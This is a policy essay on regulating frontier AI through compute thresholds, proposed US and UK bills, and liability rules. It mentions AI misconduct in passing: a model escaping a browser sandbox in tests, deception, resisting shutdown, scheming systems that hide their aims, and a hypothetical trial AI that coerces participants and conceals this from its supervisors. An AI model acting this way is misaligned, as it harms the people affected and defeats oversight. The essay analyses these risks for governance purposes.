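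Aguirre accepts this. He cites a finding that the computation needed for image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and writes that if the most capable systems improved as quickly, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long". He would let an international agency lower the cap, and he sees the cap as a way to buy time. Miotti also expected the limit to need regular revision.

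The laws in force have a different reason to change their thresholds, which is to keep pace with the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial figure meant to capture the most advanced models of the time. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. As leading developers train larger models, the Commission may have to raise the threshold to keep singling out the most advanced ones, whereas a regulator trying to keep a particular ability out of everyone's reach would have to lower it.

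California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and require another law (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). SB 53 also provides for a yearly review of its definition of a frontier model (ZwillGen, 2025), but officials can only recommend a change to the legislature.

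A fixed computing threshold works better as an early warning than as a barrier. The first model with a new ability usually comes from a company with enormous computing power, so a disclosure law will probably cover it. Companies that copy the ability a year or two later may need only a tenth as much computing power, so their models could fall below the threshold. Governments would still have learned from the first model that the ability was possible, but a ban would have to stop the copies too.

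### Computing power that the count misses

Developers can also make a model more capable after the initial training run, often through reinforcement learning on practice attempts. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the parameters stay fixed at that stage.

Suppose the company with the 500-billion-parameter model generates 30 trillion tokens of practice attempts. This adds 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the original 4.5 × 10²⁵. Learning from half of those tokens adds about another 3 × 10²⁵, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶, just above the American threshold. The state laws include reinforcement learning, so the model should count as a frontier model. But if the company persuaded a court that generating attempts was using the model, not training it, the total would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ and the laws would not apply.

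Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, a less capable model that OpenAI had released earlier that year. If so, a regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have examined the weaker one first. OpenAI seems to have gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it would have from a larger initial training run. This may have been a temporary exception, because Epoch expected later models to use more compute again.

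None of the four laws counts the computation a model does when people use it, although a model that reasons for longer often gives better answers. Aguirre compares three OpenAI models on a test of advanced science questions, on which human experts averaged 70%. GPT-4o scored 56%, while o1 and o3, which reason before answering, scored 78% and 88%. Some of this improvement came from extra training, not longer reasoning. The training total is the same whether a customer lets the model reason for a second or a day. It is also the same whatever software is used around the model, and GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from a single training run.

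A developer could also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Aguirre would add the computing power used to train the large model to the small one's total. The Illinois definition covers changes to an existing model, so it is doubtful whether it covers a new model trained on another's answers. If it does not, the small model could gain much of the large one's ability and stay far below the threshold.

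### Using compute only as a filter

These weaknesses matter less if the compute threshold determines only which models a regulator examines, and capability tests determine what happens next. A developer whose harmless model crossed the threshold would then face a test rather than lose the whole project, so the regulator could set the threshold low.

Suppose 300 models a year cross a low computing-power threshold and a first test of each costs $200,000. If 20 of them do well enough to need a full examination at $5 million each, the programme costs $160 million a year, about a thirtieth of what a single false alarm cost in the earlier example.

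The filter would still miss efficient and specialised models. The EU can catch some of these because the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold, but the state laws include no such power. A legislature could also set lower thresholds for dangerous fields such as biology, as the 2023 order did.

Compute can also trigger rules before training, which capability tests cannot do because the model doesn't exist yet. Such rules have to rely on a forecast, and planned compute is the easiest part of the forecast to check. A regulator could require a developer to register any run expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, then to stop and test the model each time its total compute doubled from that level. A run that ended at 10²⁶ FLOP would stop for tests at 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁵. If the first test found a dangerous ability, the developer would have used only a fifth of the planned compute, and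 the regulator could act before the model became more capable.

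## How do proposed statutes draw the line?

A developer can continue after registration and testing unless somebody has the power to stop it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create that power and ban some systems outright. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, and introduced it on 23 September. The bill has three rules with separate triggers: a permanent ban on superintelligence, a ban on systems with traits that could lead to it, and a temporary pause for any system trained with enough computing power.

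### Two ways to count as a superintelligence

Sanders's bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Because the second definition concerns a single danger rather than general ability, it could cover a system that excelled only at virology and computer intrusion, which the first would miss.

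The sponsors narrowed the first definition before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The later release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Suppose testers find that a model is better than people in 15 of 40 domains, equal in 10 and worse in 15. It matches or exceeds people in 25 domains, which a court might well call a broad range, so the summary's wording would probably ban it. The later wording would not, because the model exceeds people in only 15 domains, which is less than half.

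The summary also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the level, but the later release does not mention modification. The earlier wording would have mattered for a model that falls short of human performance until a customer connects it to tools and a short program that keeps it working towards a goal. Without that wording, the developer could argue that the customer built the superintelligence.

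Both versions leave room for argument about which humans to compare a model with. A model might outperform a typical adult at chemistry, tax law and Portuguese but do worse than a chemist, a tax lawyer and a native speaker in their own fields. The prosecution would therefore argue for the typical adult as the benchmark, and the defence for the experts.

The second definition is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. A prosecutor would have to rely on evidence of lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers, resisting shutdown and helping to design weapons. The bill also restricts these abilities directly, as precursors.

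### The precursors

The bill also restricts systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which, as Reason explains, means a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and this includes deployment inside a company. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five:

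- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development;
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

The sixth may be the ability to resist shutdown, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists among the dangerous capabilities the sponsors want to prohibit.

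The precursor ban would have applied to the breach at Hugging Face, because it covers a model that a company is still testing. But it does not seem to depend on the system's size. Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had reversed the scoring in a small drug-discovery model, which then proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. A drug company that owned such a model would have a system that could help design chemical weapons. Casar told reporters that he was excited about medical breakthroughs from AI, but the ban could prohibit some of the tools that produce them unless the bill or the regulator made an exception.

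The phrase "could lead to" may also extend the ban beyond the six listed precursors. If a court treated the list as a set of examples, a prosecutor could argue that better long-term memory or skill at designing computer chips was also a precursor. If the list is complete, an unlisted route to superintelligence would be legal until the system met one of the two main definitions.

### The pause and the new department

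The third rule sets its threshold by computing power. According to Stan, development of any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop as soon as the bill became law. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that wanted to build or sell such systems would then need a charter from the department, much as a bank needs one to open. Roll Call adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of experts would advise the department.

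This could take years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises American lenders, opened a year after Congress created it in 2010 and issued its main mortgage rule 18 months later. If a pause also lasted two and a half years and training became three times as efficient each year, a developer could stay below the pause's compute threshold and still develop an ability that now takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training. Preventing that would then depend on the precursor ban.

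The pause could also end too soon, because it depends on staff and rules, and a president who disliked the law could appoint people who would write clear but lenient rules. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Scientists could not extend the pause if their role was limited to advice.

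The bill's ban on superintelligence is permanent, and Congress would have to repeal it even if scientists unanimously agreed that superintelligence was safe. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would allow development once there was a scientific consensus that it was safe, along with public support. The bill therefore requires more than the Statement before anyone could develop superintelligence, but less before companies could resume training very large models, since a department could allow that without any consensus among scientists.

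Sanders and Casar compare the penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A person who violated or tried to get around any of the three rules could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

### GPT-6 Astra under the bill

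OpenAI has published enough about GPT-6 Astra for a rough comparison with each clause, but a court would need the exact wording and much more evidence.

| Clause | Would Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Trained on 10²⁵ operations or more | Almost certainly. Aguirre's figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, is already twice the limit. |
| Beats humans in most domains | Arguably, if the comparison is with a typical adult. Probably not if it is with experts, since Epoch AI found that even the later GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard it expects of an employee. |
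| Can destroy or disempower humanity | OpenAI has published no evidence that it can. |
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Probably, if automating part of the work is enough. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, but the company rates Astra below High for self-improvement. |
| Gets around restrictions to hack into computers | Yes. It broke out of a web browser's protective enclosure in OpenAI's tests. |
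| Helps to design weapons | Probably. OpenAI rates it High in biology and chemistry, a level that it defines by meaningful help to novices. |
| Deceives humans | Probably, if writing a convincing lie on request is enough. |
| Modifies its own functions | Possibly, if rewriting the software around the model counts. |

A single precursor is enough to make a model illegal, so Astra's skill at hacking would make it illegal even if every other clause were in doubt. OpenAI's refusals and monitoring might not help, because the first precursor refers to a "capacity" and Astra keeps its capacities when it refuses to use them. OpenAI would break the law by keeping the model on its own servers, and an investor who paid for its successor might break it too.

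The sponsors do not seem to expect the department to destroy every such model. According to their summary, it would supervise the destruction of superintelligence but only "the removal of dangerous capabilities" from other systems. A dangerous capability is difficult to remove when it is also useful. A model that finds a flaw in a program to repair it can usually find the same flaw for an attacker, so removing its hacking ability would probably make it a worse programmer.

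Because the rules overlap, if the precursor ban is absolute, the department could also never approve a model like Astra, however good its safeguards were. It would review only models that used a lot of computing power but had none of the listed traits, and there may be few of those. The bill would work more smoothly if a precursor triggered a stricter review and only models that failed it were banned.

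### Does the bill outlaw today's AI by mistake?

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories now build. The best evidence for this is the sponsors' own release, in which they assert that models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", two of the traits the bill lists. A system that automates research meets the first precursor without any measurement of speed, even if people disagree about how much acceleration counts as great.

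The sponsors might reply that the bill is meant to cover current models. In the release, Casar said it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of humans. A legislator who thinks current models are already dangerous has no reason to exempt them. The objection is stronger against the bill's title, which suggests to voters that the bill bans a future technology, even though the precursor clause would also take away products they use at work.

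Reason also criticises the bill for never defining recursive self-improvement, a term that appears in it only once. The omission matters less because the ban depends on the words "automate or greatly accelerate", which cover the same activity. But those words are also imprecise. In 2016 Google researchers trained a program to design neural networks, a job previously done by people. The program automated part of AI research, but hardly anybody would say it was one step away from superintelligence.

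The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. American criminal law generally treats people as reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. Suppose a company's forecasters estimate a 30% chance that a planned model will be able to automate AI research, and the chief scientist reads their report and starts training the model. If it turns out to have that ability, she may have committed a crime punishable by 20 years in prison. Anyone who trains a frontier model takes some risk of this kind.

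There is still a case for punishing her. If the law required intent, she could say she had hoped the model would be weaker, and that would be hard to disprove. The law could instead require recklessness, as it can for a drunk driver who kills someone without intending to. But recklessness still requires that she knew about the risk, so the company might protect her by never asking for a forecast. A separate duty to forecast a model's abilities would remove that temptation, and companies could include the forecast in the plans they would submit to the department before development.

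Casar told reporters, according to Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI, and that in no other industry do companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk. Sanders argued that it would be irresponsible to let companies build more advanced products when their leaders admit to losing control. His office accused the companies of promising to halt if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and then taking no "meaningful steps" to do so. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training that summer. But OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, which supports Casar's point about voluntary commitments.

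Some people in the industry agree with the sponsors. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Such support is evidence that the fear is sincere, but doesn't show whether the precursor clause is well drafted. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary".

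### Testing without a veto

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already introduced a more measured bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), in September 2025. It applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill, and would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which also runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories.

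Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over detailed information about their systems, including the model and how they trained it. The text on congress.wiki forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system without meeting these duties and sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. A year of fines at the minimum rate would cost a company with $20 billion in annual revenue about 1.8% of that revenue.

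The department would have 90 days to start the programme. According to Congress Docket, its testers would attack each system with methods as sophisticated as those of real attackers, and some of the tests would be classified. Independent assessors would take part where feasible. The testers would report the risks to the developer and work out ways to contain dangerous systems. They would also help Congress assess the danger of superintelligence and propose options for government oversight.

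The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses its definition of superintelligence to guide research and does not ban systems that meet it. The definition covers systems that can do all three of the following, or could easily be modified to do so: work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and potentially change their own functions in ways that escape human control. Because this definition requires agency, a version of Bengio's Scientist AI that only answered questions might fall outside it. The main Sanders–Casar definition has no agency requirement. The third property is close to one of the Sanders–Casar precursors, but under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill it would not be enough on its own to make a system a superintelligence.

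| Rule | Trigger | Consequence | Who judges | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Beats humans in most domains or tasks, or can destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent ban on development and deployment | Department of Artificial Intelligence; a court for criminal charges | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |
| Sanders–Casar ban on precursors | Any one of six traits | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying | The same | The same |
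| Sanders–Casar pause | 10²⁵ operations or more | Development stops until the department has staff and rules, then needs a charter and approvals | Department of Artificial Intelligence | The same |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Disclosure and testing | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would punish a developer for refusing a test but not for failing one. If testers found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, the developer would receive a report and could still release the model, provided it had met its duties under the programme. Congress would then have to decide whether to act, which may take too long if the company plans to release the model the following week.

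The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence and would prefer a ban, nevertheless strongly supports the bill. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* supports it because the government would learn about the most advanced systems before they reached the public. MIRI also likes the bill's focus on loss of control and on scheming, in which a system hides its real aims from the people in charge of it. The bill would require a plan for permanent federal oversight, so a stricter law could follow once officials had evidence from their own tests. An official who had tested 20 models would be better placed to list precursors than the sponsors were in 2026.

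### The British bill

In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports. ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti leads, drafted it to prevent the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom and beyond. It is a private member's bill, proposed by an individual member of Parliament rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. The exceptions usually have the government's help, as the bill that legalised abortion did in 1967. A British ban would matter in practice because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but a company could move a training run abroad unless the law also covered what it did there.

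### Should the law name the outcome or the precursors?

A legislature can ban AI systems that could cause an outcome it fears, such as the disempowerment of humanity, or ban systems with traits that might lead to that outcome. The Sanders–Casar bill does both, and each method has a different weakness.

A ban on the outcome is hard to evade by redesigning the product, because it applies to any superintelligence, however it was built. It also leaves useful systems below the line alone. But evidence of a violation may not exist until the system does, and by then the system may be able to resist the people enforcing the law. Before that point, a developer can say in good faith that its next model won't be a superintelligence, and no prosecutor could prove otherwise. The threat of prison could still deter investors from funding a company that announced superintelligence as its goal, though the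 company might respond by keeping that goal private.

Regulating precursors lets the government act earlier, but lawmakers have to choose how precisely to describe them. Suppose the law banned any model that could complete an eight-hour AI research task without help. A developer could divide each task into four two-hour jobs, or train one model to design experiments and another to write the code, so that neither had the banned ability alone. A ban on any system that helps to "greatly accelerate" research would prevent both workarounds, but it might also cover ordinary programming tools.

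The same problem arose in American drug law. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 lists banned drugs by name, and chemists responded by selling slightly altered, unlisted molecules. In 1986 Congress extended the law to drugs "substantially similar" to the listed ones. This stopped some of the evasion, but defendants then disputed which drugs were similar enough to count. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew that the law controlled the substance, or knew the features that made it count as similar. The Sanders–Casar bill also uses broad definitions but requires only recklessness rather than knowledge.

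This combination may also be vulnerable in court. American judges can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and a phrase such as "could lead to" superintelligence is open to that challenge. Judges usually tolerate more vagueness in rules that carry only civil penalties, such as a refusal to grant a licence.

Congress could therefore describe each precursor broadly in the statute and have the department publish specific tests for it, updating them as developers found ways around them. A model that seemed to have a precursor would lose its approval even if it had passed the current tests. Only people who continued after the department had told them in writing to stop could go to prison, since they could hardly claim not to know what the law required. A developer could keep working until the notice arrived, but a short automatic hold whenever a company's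 own tests found signs of a precursor would cover most of that period.

### A narrow bill on recursive self-improvement

Casar now wants to start with one precursor, recursive self-improvement (RSI). On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, he posted "Ban RSI". In a podcast interview released five days later, he proposed a "skinny bill", as quoted by Reason, that would stop RSI from continuing unchecked until people had better control of the situation, and he thought it might attract Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, so the skinny bill has no definition of its own yet.

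Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had a similar idea earlier. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported on 29 September that his planned legislation on the AI industry would include a temporary ban on recursive AI.

Whether a narrow bill has any effect will depend on its wording. At the launch of the larger bill, Casar said that it targeted recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams describes as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". A laboratory's agents might design 200 experiments a week, write the code and run them, while a scientist spends an hour choosing the ten most promising results. If the law banned only research without human input, that hour would make this legal. If it banned systems that can automate research, the laboratory would have to shut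 its agents down, even if they had sped up progress only slightly. If it banned great acceleration of progress, the case would depend on the kind of estimate that METR made for Anthropic, which has a wide margin of error.

A legislature could avoid all three problems by regulating a practice instead of an ability. For example, it could forbid companies to use a model in developing its successor until outside examiners had tested the model and approved that use. An inspector could then use company records to establish which model did the work and when examiners approved it, without calculating how much the model sped up development. This rule would have covered the unreleased models that Anthropic's staff were using during METR's assessment. It would also delay companies each time they wanted to give their programmers a better assistant, so it would need a deadline for the examiners or an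 exemption for minor updates.

### Prospects after the elections

None of the American bills has left committee. Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and gained two cosponsors, one from each party. The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, while S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 remained in committee. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded to the election result by calling for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

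Sanders and Casar had asked their colleagues to make the bill a top priority if Democrats won. They will have to introduce it again, because every unfinished bill lapses when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Reintroducing it gives them a chance to define recursive self-improvement and decide whether the precursor ban should apply to models already in use.

A Democratic majority would not be enough. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passed. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. Hawley's bill shows that a few Republicans will support compulsory testing, but a permanent ban and a new department go much further. Casar's narrow bill therefore has better prospects, especially if it is temporary and exempts products already on sale.

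## How could liability and insurance make crossing a line costly?

A legislature can discourage companies from crossing a threshold, without forbidding it, by making them pay for any harm that results. A company deciding whether to train a more capable model would then have to count possible damages among its costs. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that this addresses the main problem with frontier AI, which is that the developer earns the profits while other people bear most of the risk.

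### How each rule affects spending on safety

Under negligence law, an injured person has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts treat a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, according to Lawfare. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took every precaution.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Monitoring, which every competitor already uses, costs $10 million and reduces the chance to 6%. A new safety technique, which no competitor uses, costs another $30 million and reduces it to 2%.

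| Precautions | Expected damage | Company's cost under strict liability | Company's cost under negligence, if courts expect only monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Monitoring | $60 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Monitoring and the new technique | $20 million | $60 million | $40 million |

The new technique is worth buying under strict liability, but under negligence the company has no reason to go beyond monitoring. The choice of rule also affects whether the company releases the model at all, since release is worthwhile only if the model earns more than $60 million under strict liability or more than $10 million under negligence.

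Weil thinks negligence law cannot cover a company's decision to go ahead, because courts consider only whether the company took the right precautions. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He cites an English judge who said in 1951 that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. A jury could likewise decide that it was careless to release a model, however thoroughly the company had tested it. Such a verdict would work like a capability threshold, but the company would learn where the threshold was only after the trial.

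Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. A manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, and a claimant who objects to the design usually has to show that a safer one was feasible. In the example, the new technique would be evidence of a safer design, so a company that left it out might lose in court even though its competitors had left it out too. A company that used both precautions would probably not have to pay. But courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product.

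Joint and several liability lets an injured party recover the whole loss from any one of those responsible. Suppose one company trains a model, a smaller one adapts it, and together they cause $1 billion in damage. The claimants can collect everything from the larger company, which can recover no more than $50 million from the smaller one if that is all it has. Large developers would therefore have a reason to check what their customers plan to do with a model and whether those customers could pay for any harm it caused.

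### Liability above a threshold

The Future of Life Institute (2024) proposed strict liability for developing the most advanced general-purpose systems. For systems above a lower capability threshold, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it proved otherwise.

Aguirre would impose strict, joint and several liability on developers of systems that are strong in all three of his properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence). Weak, narrow or passive systems would have a safe harbour, as would systems with strong safety guarantees. The overnight coding agent described earlier was strong in autonomy and generality, so strict liability would begin when its owner installed an expert-level model. The developer could avoid this by making the agent narrower, keeping a person in control or proving that the agent was safe, though someone would have to decide whether the proof was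 good enough.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (July 2026), a model bill for American states, imposes strict liability on AI developers for catastrophes. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and damage count cumulatively over a year. The bill covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold each state can change, and that control a general model capable of causing such a catastrophe.

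The bill applies after harm has occurred, so it avoids most of the measurement problems of a prohibition. A court wouldn't need METR's time horizons to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, because the model would already have caused one. But the definition creates an abrupt boundary. If an attack killed 99 people and did no other serious damage, their families would have to rely on ordinary law and might have to prove negligence, while the families of 100 victims would not. The bill also lacks Aguirre's safe harbour for strong guarantees, so a developer with an excellent safety case would owe as much as a reckless one.

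Under the bill, a developer that lets people download its model would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes during the following five years. However, this clause refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines, and a defendant would surely point that out.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, also from July, covers smaller harms. It treats a general model as a product if it could kill or seriously injure people, cause severe psychological harm or disrupt critical infrastructure when operating without meaningful human control. To decide whether the model was defective, a court would consider its controls, its security and how well the developer had tested it. An impractical control does not rule out a defect, so a developer could not rely on an approval button that the customer had to press 400 times a night.

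The developer would escape liability if somebody else had altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. This defence would rarely help a company that released a model for download, because it should know that people will remove the safety training. Under the bill's text, a company can qualify either by training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP or by controlling a dangerous general model, so the bill would also cover a dangerous general model trained with less compute. The institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), describes the bill more narrowly, as limited to models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

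Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, with no capability threshold. Their summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines AI systems to include any software that uses algorithms to make or assist decisions, which could cover a spreadsheet as well as GPT-6 Astra. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), would let people sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A product could be found defective even if it complied with safety regulations. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in the Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse in January 2027 with the other unfinished bills.

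| Proposal | Systems covered | Main defences and exemptions | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Safe harbour for weak, narrow or passive systems, and for strong safety guarantees | Damages, with each responsible company liable for the whole loss |
| Catastrophic harm bill | General models capable of causing a catastrophe, from developers that have trained above 10²⁶ FLOP | Independent customers, distributors and cloud providers are exempt, as are universities | Damages, court orders, and penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit for harm to critical infrastructure |
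| Product liability bill | General models that could kill, seriously injure or disrupt infrastructure | Unforeseeable alteration by someone else | Those available under the state's product liability law |
| AI LEAD Act | Nearly all software that makes or assists decisions | Harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification; obvious risks, in claims about warnings | Damages, court orders and legal fees, plus civil penalties in cases brought by the US Attorney General |

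Neither of the institute's bills lets a developer argue that its model acted unexpectedly. Both also cancel contracts that make other companies pay a frontier developer's damages. Under the catastrophic harm bill, only frontier developers pay, while the product bill can also make distributors and customers liable if they helped cause the harm.

Strict liability may also prevent the release of models that do more good than harm. Suppose a developer would earn $1 billion from a model, other people would gain another $4 billion, and the expected harm is $2 billion. Releasing the model would make society $3 billion better off, but under strict liability the developer would lose $1 billion. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it lets a court take into account the benefits to other people. For example, a downloadable model that finds software flaws may help defenders more than attackers. Weil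 would keep strict liability and subsidise useful research, but the government would then have to estimate the benefits.

A threshold reduces this problem by limiting strict liability to the most dangerous models. But Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw a clear boundary between a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own and one that is merely good at finding flaws in code. A judge would also find it harder to call such abilities "abnormally dangerous" once many companies had them, because American courts tend to reserve that label for uncommon activities. A legislature could override this, as the catastrophic harm bill does.

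### The company that cannot pay

The most serious problem with liability is that a catastrophe could cost far more than any company owns. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But a company with $1 trillion in assets can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. A $3 billion safety measure that removed the risk would be worth it to society, but the company would save $2 billion on average by going without it.

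If a disaster would bankrupt a company, the company also has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that creates a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that creates a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release.

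Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a careful company has some chance of keeping its assets. In his example, a company with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in harm and has three possible safety programmes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
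|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the company would choose the basic one. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced programme if it expected the court to accept that as reasonable care, because that would cut its total cost from $60 million to $50 million. But if the court accepted only the comprehensive programme, the company would still save $140 million by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would give the company a significant reason to adopt either of the better programmes, but on these figures that is true only of the advanced one.

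The AI LEAD Act offers a partial answer, because a customer that deployed the system may have to pay if the developer is insolvent. A hospital would then have a good reason to buy from a well-insured developer, although the hospital itself couldn't pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes charging companies for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking a risky drug, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the participants as punitive damages, so each would recover $20 million on top of the $100,000.

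But the company pays the $2 billion only if the smaller accident happens. If one in ten such deployments led to that accident, the company would expect to pay only $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to match the risk.

The same calculation shows when Weil's method could work for the company with $1 trillion. Ordinary liability left $9 billion of the expected harm unpaid, so the necessary award is:

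punitive award = $9 billion ÷ chance of a smaller accident that reveals the risk

If that chance is 10%, the award is $90 billion, which the company could pay. If it is below 0.9%, the award exceeds everything the company owns. For the company to be able to pay, accidents that reveal the risk would therefore have to be at least nine times as likely as the 0.1% catastrophe. Weil accepts that his method works badly if such accidents are rare. They might be rarest with the systems that most worry supporters of a prohibition, since a system capable of hiding its aims could behave well until it could do enormous damage.

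Companies might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the risk of a large one, as Weil conceded in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest further precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the risk of a large one.

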